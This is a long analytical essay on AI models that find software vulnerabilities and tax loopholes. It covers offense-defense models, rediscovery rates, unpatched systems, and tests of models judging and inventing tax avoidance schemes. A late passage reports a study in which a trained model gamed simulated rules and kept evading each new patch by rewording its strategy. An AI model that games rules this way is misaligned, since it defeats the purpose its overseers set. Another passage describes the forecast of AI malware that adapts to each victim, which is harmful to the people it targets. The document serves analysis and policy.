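Installing updates automatically shortens the time between a fix's release and its use, but it can spread a faulty update to everybody at once. Chauvin cites the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a bad update crashed Windows computers around the world. Software makers release updates in stages partly to catch such mistakes early. As exploits get faster to write, the safest schedule becomes shorter, but it will remain longer for a machine that controls a hospital's drug pumps than for a laptop.

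Brumley and colleagues proposed sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key once most machines had a copy. This would remove the advantage of receiving a patch early. But an organisation that tests updates before installing them could not start testing until the key was released, when attackers would get it too.

Changing the disclosure deadline doesn't change what attackers can learn from the finished patch. A longer deadline gives the maker more time to write a good patch, but it also gives others more time to find the flaw. Makers and finders could also withhold technical details for longer after the patch. That would protect organisations that are slow to patch only against attackers who can't get the details from the patch itself, and there are fewer of those attackers each year. CISA recommends removing machines that nobody can patch in time or putting other protections around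 them.

A flaw found before release doesn't need a public patch that could reveal it to attackers, because nobody is running the faulty version yet. Chauvin expects AI checks before release to make new code largely free of vulnerabilities. Flaws found in code already in use still need public patches. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the programs they examined. If he is right, the surge in patches for those programs should be temporary, but many programs have not been examined this way.

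Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. That would have prevented Heartbleed, but not the missing check in the invoice shop. It also wouldn't fix routers already in use, which will keep their flaws until their owners update or replace them.

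## Who gains when both sides have the same tool?

Early access to a strong AI model gives defenders a lead of some months. Once attackers have an equally good model, both sides search the same software with the same skill, and it isn't obvious who benefits. Researchers debated this question long before language models existed, usually about source code, fuzzers or professional bug-hunters. Their mathematical models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they help show what would have to be true of AI for defenders to gain more than attackers.

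### Help that cancels out

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He concluded that under ideal conditions it helps both equally. The same argument applies to any tool that makes flaws easier to find.

Testers find the obvious bugs first, and each later one takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour exposes another bug is about K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. If K is 1 and a program has had 10,000 hours of testing, a tester or an attacker will typically need about 10,000 more hours to find a new bug.

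Suppose a new tool makes every bug ten times easier to find, and the developers use it from the start. In their 10,000 hours, they now remove the bugs that would once have taken up to 100,000 hours to find. An attacker has to look for the harder bugs that remain, but the tool makes those ten times easier to find too, so the attacker needs as long as before.

The attacker gains, however, if the tool arrives after the developers have done their 10,000 hours without it. An attacker using the tool needs only about 1,000 hours to find a bug. To restore the old balance, the developers have to search with the tool for another 9,000 hours. Nearly all the software now in use was in this position when AI models became good at finding flaws.

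Anderson's result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* depends on four conditions: there must be many bugs, they must be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one immediately. He compares it to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions don't, but sellers can use the theorem to see which conditions to worry about.

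Even if a tool doesn't change the balance between attackers and defenders, attackers may already have the advantage. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have fixed the one the attacker found is about one in a thousand.

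### A thousand flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides of a conflict invest more in software, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of zero-days starts with N flaws, and no new ones are added. Each side finds flaws at random and independently, and the number it finds is proportional to its effort until it has found them all. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and defenders have not, which assumes that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. If each side finds a share p of the flaws, attackers find N × p, but defenders have already fixed a share p of those, which leaves attackers with N × p × (1 − p).

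For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Share each side finds | Attackers find | Defenders have fixed, out of those | Attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws. Up to that point, a better tool for both sides gives attackers more new flaws than it takes away. Past it, defenders have found so many flaws that attackers struggle to find others. But even when both sides find 90 per cent, attackers still have nearly twice as many usable flaws as when both find 5 per cent.

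Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the enemy can walk round it, so completing the wall far more than doubles its value. They don't expect every conflict to turn in the defender's favour like this. A warship's defensive missiles sometimes miss, and the ship can't fire enough of them to block every path, so more missiles on both sides probably mean more hits. Software defenders may do better because a program has a finite number of flaws, and a flaw is gone once everybody has fixed it.

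Chauvin describes the same change as a move from *sparse* to *dense* search. There have never been enough people to examine more than a small part of the world's code, so attackers and defenders mostly looked in different places and found different flaws. Fuzzing has helped less than hoped because somebody has to set it up for each program, and many important programs have had little of their code fuzzed. An AI model needs much less setup. Chauvin thinks it allows dense search for the first time, which would leave attackers with few zero-days.

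The two sides may also find different shares of the flaws. If attackers find a share a and defenders a share d, attackers are left with N × a × (1 − d) usable flaws. Differential access is meant to raise d first. With d at 50 per cent and a still at 5 per cent, attackers have 25 usable flaws instead of 47.5. The extra disclosures that Mosk found at firms with early access suggest that d did rise there. But once attackers also reach 50 per cent, they have 250 usable flaws, so a head start helps most if defenders use it to find well over half of the flaws.

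Anderson's model has no such turning point because it assumes that flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, while Garfinkel and Dafoe treat all flaws as equally likely to turn up next. In Anderson's model, about as many flaws take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as take between 100 and 1,000. A tool that works ten times faster exhausts one group and brings the next within reach of both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that their pattern still holds if searching brings diminishing returns, so defenders would win eventually, but it could take a very long time.

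### Do both sides find the same flaws?

Both models assume that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. Suppose each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws, but defenders also find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers find. Attackers then have 100 usable flaws, rather than the 250 they would have if the searches were independent. If the two sides look in different places, attackers may keep nearly all 500.

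In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that the overlap between the flaws researchers find and those attackers find was tiny, and that looking for flaws might therefore do more harm than good. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and they break into machines that lack the patch. If she says nothing, there is no harm unless somebody else finds it. In the worst case, that person is a criminal who exploits it secretly until others notice, and then the public attacks happen anyway.

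Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

chance of rediscovery × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm.

The chance of rediscovery has to exceed 91 per cent if the secret attacks would do a tenth as much harm as the public ones, and 50 per cent if they would do equal harm. Rescorla expected the secret attacks to do less harm, since few people know about the flaw at that stage and heavy use of it would attract attention.

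To estimate the chance of rediscovery, he looked at whether researchers were running out of flaws to find. He followed one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no clear decline in the number of flaws discovered over time. His most favourable analysis, which used 1,391 flaws from many programs, suggested that researchers would find about half of a program's flaws in two and a half years (a later passage says three and a half). He could not rule out that the supply was practically endless. He recommended shifting some effort from finding flaws to installing patches and recovering from attacks, but warned that his data were poor.

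Later studies found more rediscovery than Rescorla expected, but still far less than 50 per cent. Taken at face value, their rates support keeping quiet, but they cover short periods, often only the time before a patch came out. The chance that somebody else finds a flaw at some point in a program's life is presumably much higher. Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, went through Microsoft's security bulletins and contacted some of the people credited in them. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 had been reported independently by two or three people. This is probably an undercount, because people have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out.

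Two larger studies followed in 2017, when Americans were debating whether their government should keep flaws secret for spying. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on data about more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws, most of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL.

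| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Another person reported the flaw before Microsoft's patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Somebody else found and disclosed the flaw within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | A different party reported the flaw before it became public | 12.7% |

Rediscovery rates vary a lot by program. Herr and colleagues found rates of 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, but only two duplicates among 57 flaws in OpenSSL. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The rates also depend on how researchers count duplicates. An earlier version of the study gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates that Google's fuzzing system had generated by itself.

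Flaws in the private stockpile usually stayed secret much longer. Ablon and Bogart estimate an average life of 6.9 years, although a quarter of the exploits lasted a year and a half or less. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that 40 per cent of the flaws became public during the 14 years covered, but fewer than 1 per cent did so within their first 90 days. It also warns that the collection is small and may be unusual. The people who built it presumably wanted flaws that others would miss, whereas browser makers receive reports of every kind from many people looking at the same product.

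The model requires the chance that defenders have already found a flaw that attackers hold, which none of these studies measures exactly. If we use their rates as a rough substitute, attackers who find 50 flaws keep between 39 and 47 of them. So overlap seems to have protected defenders very little before AI.

AI may have made it more common for different people to find the same flaw. Ozment lists similar tools among the likely causes of this rediscovery, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than human researchers do. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who examine the same code with the same AI model to find much the same flaws. The rise in duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger also suggests more overlap, but a count of duplicates does not give a rate of rediscovery.

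Attackers can try to reduce the overlap between the bugs they find and the bugs defenders find. Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on code nobody has fuzzed, and in open-source software they can look up which code this is. They could also use a different AI model from the defenders', or choose programs that defenders have not scanned. The overlap is likely to be high for a program such as Firefox, which many people examine, and low for one whose maintainer has never run a model on it.

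### Flaws that defenders find but do not fix

The formula also assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. If they fix only a share f of what they find, attackers are left with N × p × (1 − f × p). For the same 1,000 flaws:

| Share each side finds | Defenders fix everything they find | Defenders fix 80% | Defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 48 | about 49 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 |
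| 90% | 90 | 252 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 500 |

Slow repair hardly matters when each side finds only 5 per cent of the flaws, because defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers have, but it matters a great deal when both sides find nearly all of them. If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers gain from every improvement in the tool. Defenders with a perfect tool would have to fix about 95 per cent of what it finds to leave attackers with fewer usable flaws than they had when it found only 5 per cent.

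Mozilla's work on Firefox comes close to the column where defenders fix everything. Much open-source software is far from it, with about one confirmed patch for every eight flaws Anthropic has disclosed. While the other reports await a fix, attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws. High overlap protects a program only once its maintainer acts, and the greater the overlap, the more the speed of repair matters.

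### New code, new flaws

Defenders may never find nearly all of a program's flaws, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose a program gains 100 new flaws a year, and defenders find and fix the same share of the flaws present each year. If they fix 5 per cent, the number of flaws settles at about 2,000, because at that level they remove 100 a year. If they fix 90 per cent, it settles at about 111.

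That is a large improvement, but it depends on how fast people write code. If programmers with AI assistants added flaws 18 times as fast, the total would climb back to 2,000. Anderson thinks real software may settle into this kind of balance, in which the flaws in new code roughly cancel the benefit of fixing old ones. In that case, a company that adds features faster ends up with a less reliable program.

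Some evidence suggests that old code matters more than new code. Ozment traced the 43 flaws found in the operating system OpenBSD between December 1997 and May 2000, and 39 were already in the version released at the start of that period. His statistical models suggested that the supply of old flaws was shrinking. A later analysis of more data also found a decline, though it was slower and began later. However, OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, and there had been little time to find flaws in the newest code.

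Defenders who check every change with a good model before release also have an advantage, because attackers have to look for flaws the model missed. The advantage is smaller for open-source projects that develop in public, where an attacker can read a change as soon as a programmer submits it.

### How much is left to find?

The models therefore reach different conclusions about AI mainly because nobody knows how many flaws a better AI model would still find. Chauvin's personal estimate is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If he is right, 200 to 300 of every 1,000 severe flaws remain in that code, and no later AI model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did.

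His main reason is that nobody had properly searched most of this code. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that earlier models had missed, but often nobody had asked those models to look. He also thinks most severe flaws are easy to see for someone looking for them in the right piece of code, even when they are hard to exploit. The missing check in the invoice shop is an example. He makes an exception for a few kinds of flaw, such as weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols and bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. He is least sure how many of the cryptographic weaknesses better models will find.

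The opposite view, which Chauvin considers reasonable, is that each new generation of models will find subtler flaws. Mozilla's searches of Firefox offer some support for this. Mozilla had already searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as the earlier model had. Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time, but a difference that large is hard to explain by effort alone.

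New ideas can also reveal flaws that nobody was looking for. Anderson describes the specialised processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs, which had been in use for some 20 years with few outsiders paying them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A 1999 census of known kinds of flaw would have missed all the flaws behind these attacks.

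Later models will provide a rough test of Chauvin's estimate. If earlier searches found 75 per cent of the severe flaws in a program, and a new model searches the original code independently, about 75 per cent of the severe flaws it finds should already be known. A much lower figure would mean that many more flaws remain than Chauvin estimated, but a high figure would be less informative because similar models can find and miss the same flaws.

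Chauvin's estimate also covers only the code that Mythos Preview reviewed. It would put defenders past the halfway point for that code, but they may still be near 5 per cent for a program that no defender has examined with a good model. If attackers find half the flaws in each, they have 125 usable flaws per 1,000 in the reviewed program and 475 in the other.

### Who loses when the average improves

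A tool can make software safer on average and still make some people's computers easier to attack. Suppose two machines run the same program with 1,000 flaws, and one installs every patch immediately while the other never installs any. If attackers can work out the flaw from each patch, they can attack the second machine with every flaw that attackers or defenders have found.

| Share each side finds | Usable against the updated machine | Usable against the machine without updates |
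|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| 50% | 250 | 750 |
| 90% | 90 | 990 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose that nine machines in ten install every patch and the tenth installs none. As both sides go from finding half the flaws to finding 90 per cent, the average number of usable flaws per machine falls from 300 to 180, but the number on the unpatched machine rises from 750 to 990. The lower average doesn't mean that everyone is safer, because the owner of the unpatched machine has gained nothing from the defenders' work.

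Whether or not Rescorla was right about the public as a whole, his argument holds for people like this owner. Reporting a flaw helps those who can install the patch and harms those who cannot, who tend to have less money and fewer staff. A large software company can run the best models on its own code, pay people to check the results, and send patches automatically. A town's water utility may depend on equipment that its maker no longer supports, and on programs that a contractor wrote years ago and nobody has examined since. It could run a cheap model on those programs, but somebody would still have to check the findings, write the repairs, and risk interrupting service to install them.

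Anderson compares a related problem to the Wild West, where bandits can gather to attack any bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men have to defend all of them. The security of a piece of software depends on how much attention it has actually received, and volunteers mostly fix the problems that annoy them. So a dull but important component may get far less scrutiny from its users than from a hostile government.

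The rise from 750 to 990 usable flaws exaggerates the change for a neglected machine, which was hardly safe before because an intruder needs only one good flaw. Many such machines have escaped serious attack because skilled intruders had more worthwhile uses for their time. Chauvin expects AI to weaken this protection. Malicious software containing an AI agent could adapt to each victim's computer and write convincing messages to everyone in the victim's address book, with no person directing it. He forecasts that AI intrusions could raise what cybercrime costs vulnerable people by a factor of ten or more, even with defences in place.

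If he is right, the organisations that gain least from AI-designed fixes will also lose the protection of being too unimportant to attack. A better model for finding flaws would do little about either problem. They would benefit more from staff to install patches and money to replace equipment that can't be patched.

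## Is finding loopholes in law the same problem?

A loophole is a use of a rule that its makers did not intend. Tax advisers look for loopholes in laws much as hackers look for vulnerabilities in programs. An AI model that finds loopholes is also dual use, since it could help a company pay less tax or help a legislator correct a bill before the vote. Governments were closing loopholes long before software existed, so tax law may show what happens when flaws are easy to find and slow to fix.

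In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Bruce Schneier defines a hack as a clever use of a system that follows its rules but defeats their purpose, at somebody else's expense. By this definition, people can hack any set of rules. A tax code resembles a program that takes a person's finances for the year and computes the tax owed. It also has bugs, only some of which are vulnerabilities. A drafting mistake in the American tax law of 2017 left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less.

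The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability. Companies such as Google and Apple used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. The flaw was in how several countries' laws fitted together, rather than in any one country's law. Other loopholes exist because a lobbyist asked for them, and Schneier compares these to the back doors a programmer might secretly add to a program.

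Schneier's more recent essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), predicts that AI models will be as good at finding tax loopholes as software flaws. He is also confident that the big investment banks are already trying this in secret. He gives no evidence for either claim, and the results of published tests are less dramatic.

### Checking a law before it passes

In *Shelter Check* (2022), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a defensive software tool. Before Congress voted on a tax bill, its staff would use the tool to compare the text with existing statutes, regulations, rulings and court decisions, and to find any combination that might let somebody avoid tax. Judges could check draft opinions the same way, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could check draft rulings.

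Checking a draft law for loopholes takes far less work than searching the law already in force. Suppose there are 100,000 legal texts, and each scheme combines two of them. Checking a new text against the existing ones means examining 100,000 pairs, while searching the existing texts means examining almost 5 billion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that tax advisers could pay for the larger search more easily than the IRS or university researchers could.

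One of their examples began in 1974, when the IRS had to decide what value a company should record for shares it had received in exchange for its own. This value, called the *basis*, matters mainly when the company sells the shares, because the taxable gain is the sale price minus the basis. The IRS ruled that the basis was zero, which normally means more tax.

The accounting firm PwC later found a way to use the ruling to avoid tax. Many American companies had foreign subsidiaries holding cash on which they had paid little US tax. If a subsidiary sent the cash home as a dividend, the parent company owed tax on it. PwC's clients instead set up a new American subsidiary. The foreign subsidiary gave the new one the cash and some of the foreign subsidiary's own shares, and received the new subsidiary's shares in return. Under a separate rule, the parent owed tax when its foreign subsidiary acquired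 American property such as these shares, but the taxable amount depended on the property's basis. Under the 1974 ruling the basis was zero, so PwC argued that the parent owed no tax.

A company with $100 million of cash could have owed up to $35 million on the dividend at the 35 per cent corporate rate then in force, but under the scheme it claimed to owe nothing. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, 32 years after issuing it, after the scheme came to light. Blair-Stanek and colleagues do not say when PwC devised the scheme or how much tax it saved in total.

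One more sentence in the original ruling could have prevented the scheme by excluding deals in which a company handed over anything besides its own shares. But that sentence is much easier to write in hindsight. In 1974 the software would have had to flag this combination without also flagging thousands of harmless ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues would accept many false alarms, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting schemes that don't work. Anthropic's backlog of more than 31,000 unchecked software findings suggests that this checking could take many lawyers a lot of time.

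### Can models find real schemes?

Early language models had trouble with the tax code. AIwire (2023) reported that GPT-3 correctly answered about 70 per cent of basic yes-or-no questions about it, where random guessing would score 50 per cent.

For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek and colleagues turned 36 known American tax schemes into test cases. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, which leaves out the details needed to copy them. An expert spent at least nine hours on each scheme, working out its steps and the legal provisions behind it. The researchers also changed a single step in each scheme to create a second version that could not work.

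They then asked four models whether each scheme was "viable". A viable scheme has a reasonable legal basis, so a taxpayer who discloses it may escape penalties even if a court later rejects it.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable, out of 36 | Broken schemes judged viable, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

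The models accepted nearly every real scheme, but they also accepted at least a third of the broken ones. When asked the stricter question of whether the broken schemes were legally correct, the first three models rejected all of them. That result means little, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken schemes until those models rejected them.

Two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to invent a scheme for each case. They received the taxpayer's situation, the goal, and the provisions the real scheme used. An expert gave top marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes and 7 of Claude's. Finding a scheme in the whole tax code without these hints would be much harder.

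One of o1-preview's schemes, described in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Tax Notes, 2025), seems to be new. It would let one investor in a shared fund claim most of a loss while the other investors took most of the matching gain. The expert thought it would work, but only a court could decide whether it does.

The models were poor at judging schemes that other models had invented. For the three stronger models, the rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Somebody therefore has to check each idea, as with AI-written patches, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

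### Flaws that disable a law

Some legal flaws do damage without saving anyone money. Greg Sadler and Nathan Sherburn (2025), of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, call one kind *Legal Zero-Days*. They define one as a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact, that takes effect at once without a lawsuit. It must also come from outside the legal system, seriously disrupt government or society, and take weeks or months to fix.

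The paper's main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several sitting members turned out to be dual citizens under other countries' laws. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister and threatened the government's majority, and the matter took about 18 months to resolve. The example fits the definition imperfectly, because Australia's High Court had to rule on who was disqualified.

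To test models, Sadler and Sherburn had volunteer lawyers plant flaws in real legislation, which took three to ten hours per puzzle. One lawyer changed a few definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct people would expect it to forbid. Each model received the original and altered texts and had to find the serious flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10.0 per cent, and five other models scored between 1.9 and 6.7 per cent. The margin of error on the best score was 13.5 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

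The low scores are surprising, because a model could compare the two texts and see every change, much as an attacker studies a software patch. The hard part was presumably working out why a change mattered. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model that noticed a different real flaw got no credit. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts to do much better but report no human scores. All six models date from the first half of 2025.

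### Simulated rules and automatic tax returns

Later research has moved from asking models for loopholes to training them in settings that reward exploiting them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets. They removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then trained a small open-weight model to score as highly as possible under the remaining rules in a simulation. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies exploited those that 61 per cent of the removed amendments had closed.

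The training probably contributed little to this result, since the untrained model reached 54 per cent with the same number of attempts. The loopholes are also publicly documented, so some may have been described in the model's pretraining data. The trained model found 52 per cent of the loopholes that the researchers had planted themselves, where memory should help less. Another AI model played the institution, so the results do not show that these strategies would work against a real regulator.

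The study is more informative about repair. Each time the model succeeded, the system added a rule against its strategy. Many of these rules banned the strategy as written without removing what had made it profitable, and the model then found a version that complied with the new wording. Many AI patches fail in much the same way. In runs of 100 rounds, the model generally kept finding loopholes to the end, including 46 in the American government's purchasing rules.

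The most recent models have mostly been tested on a simpler task, working out how much tax somebody owes. In *Law And Order* (2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues report that GPT-6 completed 38 per cent of American tax returns without a mistake, or 66 per cent with web search. They then had it translate the tax forms and official instructions into a program, run the program on worked examples, and correct the parts that gave wrong answers. The finished program correctly completed all 51 returns in the final test.

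At least some law can therefore be turned into a program that people can test. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because the instructions need little legal interpretation and each return has one right answer. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype that searches a formal version of the rules for avoidance schemes. Simulated taxpayers try different sequences of actions to find which are profitable. Translating the law for such a search is expensive, so cheap and reliable automatic translation would make the method much more practical for tax advisers as well as governments.

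Finding unclear wording in a law is easier to automate, but the results are hard to interpret. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a model flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. Legislators are often vague on purpose, and an ambiguity is a loophole only if somebody can gain from it.

### Fixing a law and fixing a program

| Question | Software | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue the fix? | Usually the maker | The legislature, the tax authority or a court, depending on the flaw |
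| How long does it take? | Often days or weeks | Sometimes days for a ruling, often years for a statute |
| Does it reach everyone at once? | No, only those who install it | Usually, from the date it takes effect |
| Can anyone test whether an exploit works? | Yes, by running it | Not conclusively, until a court decides |
| Is using the flaw lawful? | Usually not, on somebody else's system | Often, though a court may still demand the tax |

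When a tax authority can act alone, it may close a loophole as fast as a software maker fixes a vulnerability. The American tax law of 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes, and some people tried to get around the cap by paying their 2018 taxes early. According to Schneier, the IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this was mostly not allowed. Statutes take much longer to change, partly because the people who profit from a loophole lobby to keep it. His 2026 essay gives the example of carried interest, a tax break that several administrations have tried and failed to end. Software makers can also be slow, but their customers rarely lobby against a fix.

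A new law applies without anyone having to install it, so tax law has no exact equivalent of a router that never gets patched. But legislators can leave a loophole open temporarily for its existing users. Ireland closed the Double Irish to new companies in 2015 but let companies already using it continue until the end of 2020.

A tax scheme is harder to develop than an exploit because there is no test for whether it works. A tax adviser can only estimate how a court would rule, perhaps years later. AI may make the estimate worse. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* warns that models can invent precedents and misquote regulations in polished, professional language. An invented case can go unnoticed until somebody looks it up, whereas a call to a nonexistent function will usually make a program fail when it runs.

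It is harder to control who uses a model to find legal loopholes than who uses one to write software exploits. Breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime, so an AI company has a good reason to ask who wants to write exploits. A tax adviser looking for loopholes is usually doing a lawful job and could pass any identity check. Blair-Stanek and colleagues restricted access to their own data. They gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, and offer the rest only to researchers who want to help fight tax avoidance.

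### Two protections that software mostly lacks

A court can refuse to give effect to an abusive tax scheme, so finding a loophole does not guarantee a tax saving. Under the doctrine of *substance over form*, an American court may tax a transaction according to what it really achieved, even if each step followed the wording of the law. The taxpayer then owes the original tax and sometimes a penalty. Software has no equivalent to this doctrine. If the invoice shop's program shows a stranger's invoice to a visitor, no later ruling can undo the disclosure. The smart contracts in EVMbench are an extreme case, because they pay out before any court could step in.

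This protection is only partial. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the Summa Holdings case, in which business owners combined two tax breaks that Congress had created more than 20 years apart. One exempted certain companies that collected commissions on exports, and the other let retirement accounts grow tax-free. The owners' retirement accounts owned the export companies, so the commissions escaped tax. The IRS challenged the arrangement and lost, because Congress had explicitly enacted both provisions. Courts also can't reject a scheme that the tax authority never notices.

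Disclosure rules are meant to help the tax authority notice suspicious schemes. Americans who use a type of transaction that the IRS has marked as suspicious must report it or face penalties, and Britain has required the promoters of certain schemes to disclose them since 2004. Some American rules name a particular scheme, while others apply when an adviser insists on secrecy or promises to refund part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenges the scheme. The IRS can therefore learn of a scheme before it understands how the scheme works.

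In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed extending these rules to strategies that advisers find with AI tools unavailable to the public. They wanted to exempt ordinary research tools, but the exemption now looks far too wide. The rule would not have covered the apparently new scheme, because it came from o1-preview, which anybody could use at the time. Britain plans to let tax inspectors examine the software behind tax figures. In *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, Ingham (2026) expects the change to apply in 2027. The power would let inspectors check how somebody calculated a figure, but it would not make advisers reveal their schemes in advance.

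A similar duty to disclose would do little to stop software attackers. Disclosure works in tax because most users of a scheme want to stay within the law and would rather report it than risk a penalty. A ransomware gang is already committing a serious crime, so it would be unlikely to report its exploits.

### What software defenders can learn from tax law

A tax code that legislators rarely amend is more like an old router than like Firefox, because its flaws often remain after they are found. Suppose that a tax code has 1,000 loopholes, that advisers and the government search it with equally good tools, and that the government closes only one in ten of the loopholes it finds. By the same formula as for software flaws, advisers have about 50 usable loopholes when each side finds 5 per cent of them, and 900 when each side finds them all. In this example, any improvement in the tools both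 sides use gives advisers more usable loopholes.

The case for checking rules before they take effect is even stronger in law than in software. Searching a draft for loopholes takes less effort, and nobody has yet arranged their finances around them, so fewer people have a reason to defend them. Liu and colleagues also suggest testing proposed rules with models that try to get around them. Their results suggest that people should write the corrections, or at least examine how each loophole works before accepting a model's fix.

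The comparison is much less reliable as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. A computer can check whether a model's exploits work during training, but nobody has such a check for tax schemes, and models are poor substitutes for an expert in judging them. Schneier therefore seems too confident in expecting AI to be as good at finding legal loopholes as software exploits. Better general reasoning should still help with law, as it did with exploits.

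There is too little evidence to say how much AI has already helped people find legal loopholes. Experts have graded complete AI-written tax schemes from only two models, both from 2024, and only under American law. The scores on legal zero-days are more than a year old, and exploit-writing scores have risen greatly in less time. The cost of loopholes is also unclear. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say that tax-minimisation schemes cost the American government over $600 billion a year, but the IRS estimate they cite is for all tax that people owe and do not pay on time. That includes plain evasion and leaves out schemes that the courts would uphold. A bank that had found a valuable loophole with a current model would also have strong reason to keep it secret, so we can't infer much from the lack of public examples about how many such loopholes AI has found.

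## Can defence be developed faster than attack?

If legislators check a tax bill for loopholes before the vote, they can close them before anyone profits. Differential technology development applies the same idea to technology as a whole. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that reduce risk, or slow those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

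### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, although later writers often cite his book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival, and he doubted that bans could remove them, because somebody will probably develop any feasible and commercially valuable technology unless it needs rare materials or large factories. But people can often influence which technology comes first. In his main example, a defence against tiny self-replicating machines should be ready before many countries and groups can build them.

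Bostrom treats advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains a lead over its enemies. An AI model that finds flaws for anybody who asks helps both sides roughly equally, and differential access is an attempt to gain such a lead. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal help can still shift the balance, favouring attackers at first and defenders later.

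*Superintelligence* warns about *technology coupling*. Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other, either as a necessary step towards the first or as an obvious next step after it. Speeding up a useful technology achieves little if a harmful one comes with it. Bostrom has conjectured that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Sandberg thinks the order would still matter a great deal. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, he writes, they would have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

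Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk, all of which have equivalents in software:

| Kind | How it reduces risk | General example | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a power station | A safety classifier on an AI model |
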